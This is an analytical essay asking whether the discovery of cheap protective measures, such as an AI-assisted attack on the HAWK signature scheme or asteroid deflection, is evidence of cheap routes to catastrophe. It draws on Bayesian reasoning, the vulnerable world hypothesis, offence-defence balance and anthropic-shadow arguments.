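# Does finding cheap safety measures signal cheap routes to catastrophe?

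## What the question asks and why it matters

Protection against catastrophe is usually expensive, and states or very large companies usually pay for it. Occasionally, though, one person or a small team finds a measure that removes a large danger for a modest sum. Should that discovery make them worry more about how much harm another small team could do just as cheaply? The answer affects what researchers should publish and which dangers they should work on first.

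A case from July 2026 illustrates the question. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message really comes from its sender, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST was considering it as a standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher at the AI company, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. For the smallest keys, the attack cut the expected work of a break from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the danger lay in its future use. The search kept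 a weak design out of a future standard, but someone who meant to keep the flaw secret could have found it for the same $100,000.

### The symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is that finding a cheap, powerful protective measure is evidence that a comparably cheap harmful route exists. A protective measure here is any act, tool, rule or piece of research meant to lower the chance or size of a catastrophe. A harmful route is a way someone could cause large-scale harm, intentionally or by mistake. The worry is about small actors, meaning individuals, small teams and modest organisations without the resources of a state or a very large company.

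Two people can agree with the claim and mean quite different things by it. It can mean that:

- a harmful route exists;
- a small actor could find it;
- a small actor could use it for roughly what the protection cost;
- some small actor wants to use it.

A deliberate catastrophe needs all four conditions, while an accident can happen without the motive. HAWK shows that some of them can hold without the others. A route certainly existed, since *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers had set as a challenge. Others could almost certainly have found it too. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) records that a human reached similar results later the same week, and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. But the evidence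 suggests that doing harm was not cheap, because full-sized keys were still out of reach and there were no users to rob, and the discovery gives no evidence about motive.

Much of the symmetry claim's appeal comes from moving down this list without justification, from the fact that a route exists to the conclusion that someone is about to take it. How much a find should raise the probability of each item depends on how likely the find would have been if that item were false.

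### What "cheap" has to count

Money is the easiest requirement to report, but it is a poor guide on its own, because a small actor could have enough money and still lack time, skill, access or luck.

In April 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The HAWK researcher was one person, but had access to a very large company's model. Someone outside that group could not have bought the same search at any price, but will be able to once comparable models are on general sale.

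The cost of skill is harder to estimate because much of it comes from other people's earlier work. The cryptographers Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already made progress towards an attack on HAWK, and Van Gent thinks in hindsight that one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that finding the right direction is the harder part. The $100,000 doesn't include that earlier work, and an attacker wouldn't have to pay for it either, since anyone can read the papers. The symmetry claim therefore concerns the cost of the remaining step, which years of open research can make cheap for everyone.

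Luck can also make a discovery look cheaper in hindsight than it was. Carlini and colleagues used the same model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, about four hundred times as much. The researchers warn that the smaller figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Neither figure is quite the price of the flaw, since the $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings. An attacker who can use any weakness can divide the cost among all the findings, but must budget for the whole search if only one particular weakness will do.

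Even the larger figure can leave out the cost of checking the result. Anthropic also reports an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. People also seldom publish the cost of searches that find nothing, so the known costs come mostly from searches that succeeded.

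### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard statement of the fear that mass destruction might one day be cheap. It pictures human invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

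Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could stay silent, but others would have the same idea. He could ask colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have to say why. A ban on nuclear physics would leave idle physicists guessing why it was imposed, and scientists abroad would go on working. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and states enforce a ban on the ingredients with constant surveillance and summary executions.

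State control of fissile material keeps small actors from building nuclear weapons. Price alone does not. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but that of a later American thermonuclear bomb at only about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive yield.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or something as bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every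 individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many act from ordinary self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

The residual can matter even if it is a tiny share of the population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. How easy a technology must be to use before the residual could bring down civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year producing a biological agent able to kill billions from a single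 release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Judging whether a route to catastrophe is "comparably cheap" therefore requires weighing the resources it takes against the damage it does.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also concedes that the urn is too simple, and suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. In this picture, the symmetry claim is that a certain kind of white ball tends to have a black one tied to it.

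The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. Responding in 2018 to an early version of the paper, in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether by guns, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared the theoretical lethality of weapons per dollar, found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about level, and saw no strong trend in small-actor damage. Hanson also fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios make a bad basis for policy, since equally extreme ones may be reasons against stronger government. His demand for data is fair, and it counts against any claim of steady worsening, but much less against a single jump. In the world of easy nukes, data on the damage done by individuals would have shown nothing unusual until somebody tried to make a bomb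 with the glass and the battery.

Nielsen addresses the same weakness, arguing that a world can be vulnerable for reasons nobody in it yet understands. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly seen one. Once they learn enough chemistry, it becomes trivial to start a fire that burns the sand itself and sweeps across the planet. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The example also weakens the common reassurance that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, and a person who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous ones. In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether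 it is vulnerable, and judges that bioengineering has already plausibly brought world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors. Nielsen, who has worked in quantum computing, says in the same essay that he is not a biologist, and his judgement does not supply the series Hanson asked for.

Two other replies change what to look for. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), Ćirković objects that inventions do not come out of an urn at random, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance. He also argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, and that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise many of the people in it. If he is right, motive can change even when the cost of causing harm does not. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim describes a collapse without a black ball. If a system needs all of its parts, and each part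 i fails independently with probability F_i, the whole fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − F_i). With a hundred parts that each fail one time in a hundred, the probability is about 63 per cent. Useful inventions alone could make a civilisation fragile in this way, and then there would be no harmful route for a cheap protection to signal.

### Dual use and the offence-defence balance

Knowledge, tools or materials are dual use when people can use them for benefit or harm. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this was true of technology in general. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he predicted that any attempt to separate useful subjects from harmful ones would probably break down within a decade. One reason, according to Nielsen, is that anyone who learns to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the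 same control to make it worse. He treats this as a rule of thumb, and it is a loose one. A field can be dual use even if the harmful use takes far more resources than the helpful one, but the symmetry claim holds only if the two take similar resources.

The offence-defence balance is the usual tool for comparing them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. In an example they take from earlier work, an attacker who must spend $3 million to overcome a defender's $1 million faces a balance of 3:1. Their own measure turns the ratio over, so that a higher number means an easier attack:

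R = D / A_min

Here D is what the defender invests, and A_min is the least the attacker must invest to expect a given degree of success. The example gives R = 1/3. R is always specific to a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors, so "the" balance in biology or in computing is shorthand for many different balances.

Whether the symmetry claim holds also changes as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a country building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go through the gap. The last stretch is therefore a cheap and powerful protection, and until it is built, the gap is an equally cheap way in. The symmetry claim is true at this stage but stops being true once the wall is finished.

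People also disagree about whether the offense-defense balance has been stable over history. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok took a long-run graph of conflict deaths, which shows no clear trend, as a sign of stability. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* grants that the lack of a trend is interesting but argues that conflict deaths don't measure the balance, because they depend on how often people choose to fight as well as on how easily they can do harm.

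### Seven cases

Thought experiments cannot settle how often a cheap protection has a cheap harm tied to it. Seven real cases offer something to check the claim against:

- deflecting asteroids;
- finding and repairing flaws in software;
- the WannaCry and XZ Utils attacks on computer systems, each of which one person did much to stop;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- leaving some research undone, on mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and on the discovery of new viruses;
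- location checks and shut-off mechanisms in AI chips;
- guarding the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that let whoever holds a copy run the model.

The same questions apply to each. Who found the protection, and how much money, time, skill, access and luck did it take? What did it reveal to someone who wanted to cause harm? What would it have taken to cause that harm? Did the protection remove the danger, or could the next person who finds the route still use it?

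## How a cheap protection could be evidence of a cheap harm

The seven cases can count for or against the symmetry claim only if the claim has a definite form. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, supplies one. Let H be the hypothesis that a small actor could find and use a route to catastrophe for roughly what some protection cost. Let E be the news that somebody has found that protection. Whether anyone wants to use the route is a separate matter. Then

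odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a find if the cheap route exists divided by its probability if no such route exists. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) puts the rule in words: evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they make it.

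Suppose the probability of H starts at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves it at 10 per cent. A ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent, and a ratio of 10 makes them 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The result also depends on the starting point, since a ratio of 10 raises a probability of 1 per cent only to about 9 per cent. People who accept the symmetry claim and people who reject it can agree on all of this, but they disagree about the ratio.

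Imagine a hundred fields of technology, ten of which contain a cheap harmful route. Someone finds a cheap protection in six of those ten and in 27 of the other ninety. The rates are 60 and 30 per cent, so the ratio between them is 2, and six of the 33 fields with a find (18 per cent) contain a route. A person who can name only those six cannot work out the ratio, because it depends just as much on the 27 finds in safe fields, which hardly anyone collects. If cheap protections turn up in half of all safe fields, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every dangerous field yields one.

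### What ties a protection to a harm

The ratio depends on how the protection works and why it was cheap. Five links between cheap protections and cheap harms are plausible, and some are much stronger than others.

The link between cheap protection and cheap harm is tightest for hole-closing measures, which repair one particular weakness. A householder who mends a broken window latch for a few pounds has learned that a burglar could have climbed in for nothing. Nobody can mend a latch that isn't broken, so the find almost proves that a weakness existed. It is weaker evidence for H, because many weaknesses take a lot of resources to exploit or don't lead to serious harm. The flaw in HAWK, for example, was real, but full-sized keys stayed out of reach. The ratio is therefore high only where a large share of such weaknesses would let a small actor do great damage, and where others would have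 found the same weakness, which rediscovery rates measure. The repair also removes the weakness, so the broken latch is then only a reason to suspect the other windows. How strong a reason depends on whether the same neglect or bad design produced them all.

Reversible measures work through a mechanism that can also cause the harm. A caretaker who can lock every door in a building with one key can also unlock every door with it. Such a measure demonstrates the underlying capability and leaves it in place, because it doesn't repair any weakness. But the two uses may need very different amounts of skill. Many different pushes could make an incoming asteroid miss Earth, whereas making a passing asteroid hit Earth takes a precise one. The likelihood ratio is large when the harmful use tolerates as much error as the helpful one and needs no more power.

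Defenders and attackers sometimes search for weaknesses with the same tools. When they do, a protection that took little effort to find is evidence that searching has become easier for everyone who has those tools. That makes it more likely that someone will find other weaknesses, including ones no defender has noticed yet. This inference holds only if attackers can get the tools, which a company can delay by restricting a model, and if the tools help them exploit a weakness as well as find it.

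A subtler reason is that a cheap protection can be a sign of neglect. In a field that many people have searched, someone will usually have taken the cheap protections already. Finding one suggests that few people have looked, so the dangers may be unexamined as well. That doesn't establish that cheap dangers exist. Learning that a field is neglected should move a person's estimate towards the proportion of unexamined fields that contain cheap dangers, and if that proportion is small, the evidence is modest. Neglect may also reduce the risk for a while, since attackers may not have studied the field either, but this can change once a defender publishes.

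General barriers protect against many threats without requiring knowledge of any one of them. Air filters, for example, would slow the spread of many airborne diseases, and they cost the same whether or not somebody could make a new disease cheaply. We are therefore about as likely to find a cheap filter if the harm is cheap as if it is expensive, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. However, people often build barriers because they are afraid of something. If an expert who has seen secret evidence suddenly orders filters for every office, that is a reason to worry, but the evidence is the expert's behaviour, and it would be just as strong if the filters were expensive.

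These links overlap. A new tool that finds a software flaw cheaply involves both a hole and a shared search, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two would count much of the same evidence twice. Once the details of a find are known, examining the mechanism directly is usually better than reasoning from the fact that the find was cheap.

The ratio can also fall below 1, because some fields favour the defender, with cheap protections common and cheap attacks rare. If cheap protections are found in 20 per cent of fields with a cheap harmful route and in 40 per cent of fields without one, the ratio is 0.5, and finding a cheap protection lowers the probability of a cheap harmful route from 10 per cent to about 5. Similarly, a household that learns how well a cheap smoke alarm works has some reason to think that fire is a manageable danger.

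Using the protection has a separate effect, which is easy to confuse with the evidence that finding it provides. Suppose a find has a ratio of 10, which raises the probability of a cheap route to 53 per cent, and the repair that comes with it would block nine out of ten such routes. Once everyone has installed the repair, the probability that a route remains open is about 5 per cent, ignoring any other routes the find brings to mind. If installation takes a year, the symmetry claim would be right on the day of the discovery but no longer right by the end of that year, so how long the repair takes may matter more than the ratio.

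### The arithmetic bound

One inference from a successful protection is certain. If a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by x percentage points, the probability must have been at least x before:

risk before = x + risk after ≥ x

because the risk that remains cannot be negative. A measure that takes three percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe this century shows that the chance was at least 3 per cent. For someone who had put the whole risk at 1 per cent, accepting the claim about the measure means giving up that estimate.

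The bound is of limited use as evidence because nobody observes x, the amount of risk a measure removes. People estimate x by first estimating the total risk and then judging what share of it the measure would prevent, so a high x may just reflect a high prior estimate of the danger. The bound can be used to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, but it adds evidence only when the measure's effect can be estimated independently of that prior.

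Even when x is known exactly, it doesn't establish the symmetry claim, because it sets a minimum for the total risk without identifying the source. The danger may be natural. It may be accidental, and some accidents require a series of coincidences that nobody could arrange deliberately. Or people may be able to cause it on purpose, but only at enormous cost. For example, a reliable telephone line between two nuclear-armed governments is cheap and could prevent a war that begins through a misunderstanding. Its value shows that the risk of war was substantial, but not that a small team could acquire a nuclear arsenal.

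The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used similar arithmetic to argue that large dangers must be few. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of Christiano's conversation with the research group AI Impacts, he argued that not many things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10 per cent, or there would be no expected value left. Ten such dangers would leave 35 per cent of the value (0.9 to the power of ten), and a hundred would leave less than 0.003 per cent. If this limited the number of large dangers, it would also limit the number of cheap measures that could each remove one.

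A reader who replied to the summary pointed out a flaw in the argument, which concerns where value lies and leaves open what is probable. If a person falls from a 90-storey building, most of the expected value is in the worlds where a net happens to be waiting, but the person will still almost certainly hit the ground. Christiano's point may be a good reason to plan for a robust world, since plans made for a hopeless one achieve little, but it is no reason to lower the probability that cheap harmful routes exist.

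### Two heavy tails

A broader argument for symmetry comes from the study of charity. The effective altruism movement tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good. *Counterproductive altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that much of the movement's appeal depends on the heavy tail hypothesis. This is the empirical claim that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average ones, and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruists do. On a graph of charities by effect, these would form a long, thick tail on the right. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for believing in this tail are also reasons to believe in a left tail of well-meant acts that do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones.

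Supporters of the premise cite examples of extreme success, systematic studies of how much charities differ, and the inefficiency of the market for doing good. Each kind of evidence has a counterpart for harm. For instance, there are historical examples of extreme failure, and if the market is too inefficient to pick out the best projects, it is unlikely to weed out disastrous ones reliably.

Kokotajlo and Oprea add three further arguments. First, the good that a project does is typically the product of many independent factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much each of them gains. Multiplying many such factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which most results are modest and a few are huge. Second, before anyone has studied a project closely, a reasonable estimate of its effect has to range over many orders of magnitude. Third, in the crowding-out argument, a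 person who takes up an important project may keep out somebody more competent who would otherwise have done it. The loss is then as large as the success would have been, even without a dramatic accident.

On its own terms, the case is persuasive but uneven. A product of positive numbers is always positive, so the multiplication argument gives a harmful tail only if one of the factors can change sign, which often happens. If a programme gives ten million people a medicine that turns out to hurt them slightly instead of helping them slightly, the same reach multiplies the harm. This part of the argument comes closest to the symmetry claim, because reaching ten million people costs the same either way. Crowding out is much further from it, because someone who displaces a better worker has wasted an opportunity but hasn't discovered anything a third party could use as a weapon.

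All of this concerns people who mean well. To carry it over to deliberate harm takes several more premises:

- The harm must be foreseeable. Well-meant disasters usually surprise the people responsible, and someone who wants a disaster has to know beforehand which act will bring it about.
- It must survive resistance. A charity gets funds, staff and permits because everyone expects it to help, and a project with an openly harmful aim would lose all three, and might attract the police.
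- A small actor must be able to afford it. Some of the largest backfires would need the budget of a government or a billionaire.
- Somebody must be looking. Many people search for outstanding ways to do good, and how many search for outstanding ways to do harm depends on the size and skill of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

Deception weakens the second premise, since a harmful project can pass for a charitable one, and better prediction weakens the first. Both premises are still substantial, and neither follows from the two tails. The inference needs much less for accidents. Kokotajlo and Oprea have in mind cases like a small team that wrongly believes its powerful idea is beneficial. They also observe that stopping someone else's disastrous project does enormous good, which is their case for research into downside risks.

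Records of deliberate harm show something like a heavy tail. Aaron Clauset and colleagues, quoted in *Collection of existing material on ‘impact being heavy-tailed’*, tested claims that various quantities follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. A power law was a plausible fit for wars and terrorism, but so were a log-normal and a stretched exponential. The choice matters because curves that fit the recorded events similarly well can give very different probabilities for events larger than any yet seen. A record of deaths also doesn't include what the attacks cost to carry out, so even knowing the right curve would not settle the symmetry claim.

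### Survival so far

There is also evidence against cheap routes to catastrophe, since nobody has used one yet. If such routes were common, and people able and willing to use them were common too, somebody probably would have. Bostrom attributes humanity's escape to luck, but luck becomes a less likely explanation the longer humanity goes without such a catastrophe.

This reasoning gives strong results for natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies it to the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a constant annual chance μ of wiping out the species, the probability of surviving T years would be about e^(−μT). At an annual risk of one in 87,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in ten. At one in 14,000, it is less than one in a million. The paper concludes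 that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a figure below one in 870,000.

The standard objection is that only survivors can look at the record. People could never find their own extinction in the past, however likely it had been, so its absence may seem to show nothing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) illustrate the objection with a numerical example in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Half of all possible histories then contain no eruption, 5 per cent contain one that people survive, and 45 per cent end in extinction. Of every 55 histories with survivors, 5 contain an eruption, or one in eleven. Survivors who took that for the true chance would underestimate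 it by a factor of 5.5. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. The longer humanity has survived, the stronger the reason to think that eruptions are rare. In the same example, humanity's chance of surviving twenty periods would be about six in a million if the chance of an eruption in each period were 50 per cent, and about 18 in a hundred if it were one in eleven. Someone who knows only that humanity has survived should therefore already think that eruptions are much rarer than 50 per cent. Finding that they occurred in one period out of eleven then raises the estimate, but the two effects cancel, and the best estimate ends up close to the observed one in eleven. Considering only the increase is base-rate neglect,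 like a doctor interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Much of the objection's appeal comes from an analogy. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch doesn't show whether the pond also holds small ones. Thomas agrees, as long as the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. A long human history is like the designed net, because it is likely in a safe world and unlikely in a dangerous one. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction, and so could have seen humanity die out. She would surely treat humanity's survival as evidence of low risk, and an Earthling who knows the same history has no relevant evidence that she lacks.

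There is still some disagreement about how observers should reason about their own place in the world. In a discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the same title as Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell compares two equally likely hypotheses, an annual extinction risk of 50 per cent and one of 10 per cent. After one safe year, in a world that can last two years at most, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to about 36 under both of the main rival theories. When Lukas Finnveden adds a second planet, the theories give slightly different probabilities, 35.7 and 38.5 per cent, so survival is still evidence against the higher risk under both. Finnveden thinks that a large anthropic shadow would require an unusual choice of whom to count as one's fellow observers, and Trammell knows of nobody who has argued for that choice.

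Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that the shadow implies "anthropic fragility", meaning that people are more likely to find themselves in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and unexpectedly small human actions could set it off. If that were right, a quiet past would be compatible with a very cheap route to disaster. If Thomas is right, the argument loses its main support, although a particular system might still be fragile for ordinary physical reasons.

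Even someone who agrees with Ćirković and colleagues can rely on the record for catastrophes that fall short of extinction, because devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave billions of survivors to observe it. If the chance that observers remain is 90 per cent instead of 10, the same formula gives an underestimate of about 6 per cent, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

A more serious limit is how recent the relevant technologies are. Two hundred thousand years without extinction are strong evidence about the risk from volcanoes, but very weak evidence about the risk from a new technology. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) predicts that further breakthroughs will make still more devastating weapons possible, and Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligent AI, argues that such systems would lower the barriers to creating dangerous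 technologies. Survival also has several possible explanations. There may be no cheap route to catastrophe, nobody may know of one, or nobody who knows of one may want to use it. On Nielsen's imaginary planet of flammable sand, centuries of peace were no evidence of safety, because nobody yet knew how to ignite the sand.

Suppose that a cheap route, if it exists, carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year that people could use it. Twenty years without a catastrophe then have a probability of 36 per cent if the route exists and 100 per cent if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 0.36. That lowers a 10 per cent probability that the route exists to about 4 per cent. A single year without a catastrophe has a ratio of 0.95 and lowers it only to about 9.5 per cent. Now suppose that someone also discovers a cheap protection, and that this discovery has a likelihood ratio of 2 and is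 independent of the years without a catastrophe. The probability that the route exists ends at about 7 per cent if the route would have been open for twenty years, which is below the initial 10 per cent, and at about 17 per cent if it would have been open for one.

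## Asteroid deflection and the risk of steering asteroids towards Earth

Deflecting an asteroid is a reversible measure, because a push that turns a dangerous asteroid away could in principle turn a harmless one towards Earth. This worry is older than the technology. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an assessment by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, reports that the American aerospace thinker Dandridge Cole raised it in the early 1960s and set it out with Donald Cox in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. Thirty years later, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro used it to argue against building deflection technology early. No one has stated the symmetry claim as openly in the other six cases.

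### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, wrote in the summer that a comet was about to strike Jupiter, when some people were calling for a defence against impacts on Earth. They accepted half of the idea. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would use six telescopes around the world to look for threatening objects a kilometre or more across. Its planners expected to find over 95 per cent of them within 30 years, for $300 million, and Sagan and Ostro thought that reasonable value. They opposed building the means to move such objects before anyone had found one on course for Earth. Their argument runs as follows:

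- Natural impacts that disrupt civilisation are a few hundred thousand years apart, so the chance of one in the next century is one in a few thousand.
- Any method that can move an object off a collision course can also move a harmless object onto one.
- Moving an object onto a collision course is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.
- Somebody might do it. Hitler and Stalin both ruled modern industrial states, and the technology could also fall to a religious fanatic or to careless technicians.
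- The annual chance of such misuse is unknown, but probably much higher than that of a natural impact.
- Waiting costs almost nothing, since a survey would probably give many decades of warning, and later methods should be cheaper and safer.

The argument needs much less than it may seem to, because the natural risk is so small. Call that risk r. Let s be the share of natural impacts that would arrive too soon for people who had waited to respond, and let m be the risk of catastrophe that building early adds. If deflection always works, building early lowers the total risk only when

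s × r > m

Sagan and Ostro assume that an impact causes a global catastrophe roughly once every 500,000 years, which makes r about one in 5,000 per century. Even if waiting meant having no defence at all (s = 1), building early would do more harm than good if it added more than a one in 5,000 chance of catastrophe per century. They estimate that comets, some of which give only a few months' warning, may make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. If waiting left us defenceless only against those comets, the most risk that building early could add without doing net harm would drop to one in 20,000 per century. They also doubted that civilisation could afford a system able to stop such comets, and a system that could not stop them would bring s closer to zero.

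Few people would confidently put the chance of misuse of a powerful new technology below one in 20,000 per century. But m, the added risk from misuse, includes only catastrophes that would not have happened otherwise, so a tyrant who uses an asteroid instead of an equally destructive weapon does not increase it. Sagan and Ostro had good evidence for r, the natural impact risk, from craters on the Earth and Moon, but their only evidence for m was the history of tyrants.

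Sagan and Ostro's confidence about waiting is well justified for the largest asteroids but less so for smaller ones. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), which compares deflection methods, points out that a technology is useless if it can't be developed between the discovery of a threat and its arrival. Asteroids about a hundred metres across are far more numerous than kilometre-sized ones, and astronomers have found a much smaller share of them. One of these could destroy a city with little warning, though it would not end civilisation. Preparing early is therefore easier to justify as protection against regional disasters than against the global one Sagan and Ostro had in mind.

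### Four replies

In its assessment, Founders Pledge argues that Sagan and others overstated the danger. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had written, citing Sagan, that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century, but it revised its page in late 2024 to reflect Founders Pledge's arguments. Founders Pledge makes several replies to different parts of the original argument.

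One argument is that Earth is a tiny part of the space an asteroid could pass through, so it is much easier to miss than to hit. Attackers therefore need better tracking and aim than defenders, and probably a way to correct the course. This refutes the claim that the two tasks are equally easy, which Sagan and Ostro imply when they ask whether it is wise to develop a technology that can do both "with equal facility". It is weaker against their more careful statement that the difference in difficulty is smaller than orders of magnitude, because Founders Pledge does not quantify the difference. The argument also leaves out that an attacker can choose among thousands of objects, while defenders must deal with whichever one is coming.

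Founders Pledge also argues that defenders could push the asteroid away again. That would require deflection technology, which Sagan and Ostro advised against building. The argument therefore mainly undermines the premise that waiting is harmless, because if one state builds a deflection system while the others wait, the others may be unable to counter it. The argument also offers little reassurance while only one country has the technology. Sagan and Ostro had considered spreading it among many nations so that each could check the rest, but called the idea "wildly unrealistic".

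Asteroids are also slow and hard to hide. A 2002 study by the research organisation RAND, which Founders Pledge quotes, found that an asteroid weapon would take months at best to arrive after the decision to use it. By then the dispute might be over, and the target would have had time to respond. For states with ordinary military aims, these drawbacks nearly rule out asteroid weapons, especially as a large impact would damage the attacker's own climate. They are less likely to deter someone who wants destruction for its own sake. Founders Pledge also argues that militaries don't seek maximum damage, but considers this probably its weakest objection because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use. Sagan and Ostro had already accepted that many nations would probably be watching any suitable asteroid, but they doubted that all of them would share what they saw.

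The strongest reply is that anyone able to steer a large asteroid could cause mass destruction more cheaply in other ways. This would hold even if aiming were easy and the attacker were a fanatic, because it concerns m, the risk that deflection technology adds. Sagan and Ostro considered asteroids especially dangerous partly because they knew of no other way for a handful of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. Founders Pledge responds that contagious biological weapons would be simpler and much cheaper. If so, early deflection research adds very little risk of deliberate catastrophe, though the same argument implies that biological weapons are a serious danger.

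The balance could change if people settle other planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that asteroid bombardment would then become more plausible, because settlers on Mars would not suffer from a ruined climate on Earth and might move asteroids routinely for mining. Founders Pledge, which discusses the book, accepts that the risk may rise but expects any civilisation with that much energy to have faster and more precise weapons. It would rather fund arms control that does not depend on predicting the next weapon.

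### What the DART test measured

Until 2022, nobody had tried the technology both sides were arguing about. On 26 September that year, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission* gives a total of $324.5 million. That equals the sum of the listed development and operating costs, so the $68.8 million listed separately for the launch is either part of the development cost or missing from the total.

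NASA had said it would count the DART test a success if it changed Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos, which took just under 12 hours, by 73 seconds. The crash shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, about 27 times as much. Andrews (2026), in *In a first, NASA changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun*, explains that the crash threw off far more rock than expected, and that the spray pushed the asteroid like the jet of a rocket. Researchers had also predicted no detectable effect on Didymos, but O'Neill (2026), in *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun*, reports that later measurements showed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun had shortened by 0.15 seconds. This was the first time a human-made object had measurably changed the path of a natural body around the Sun. The test could not have put the pair on course for Earth.

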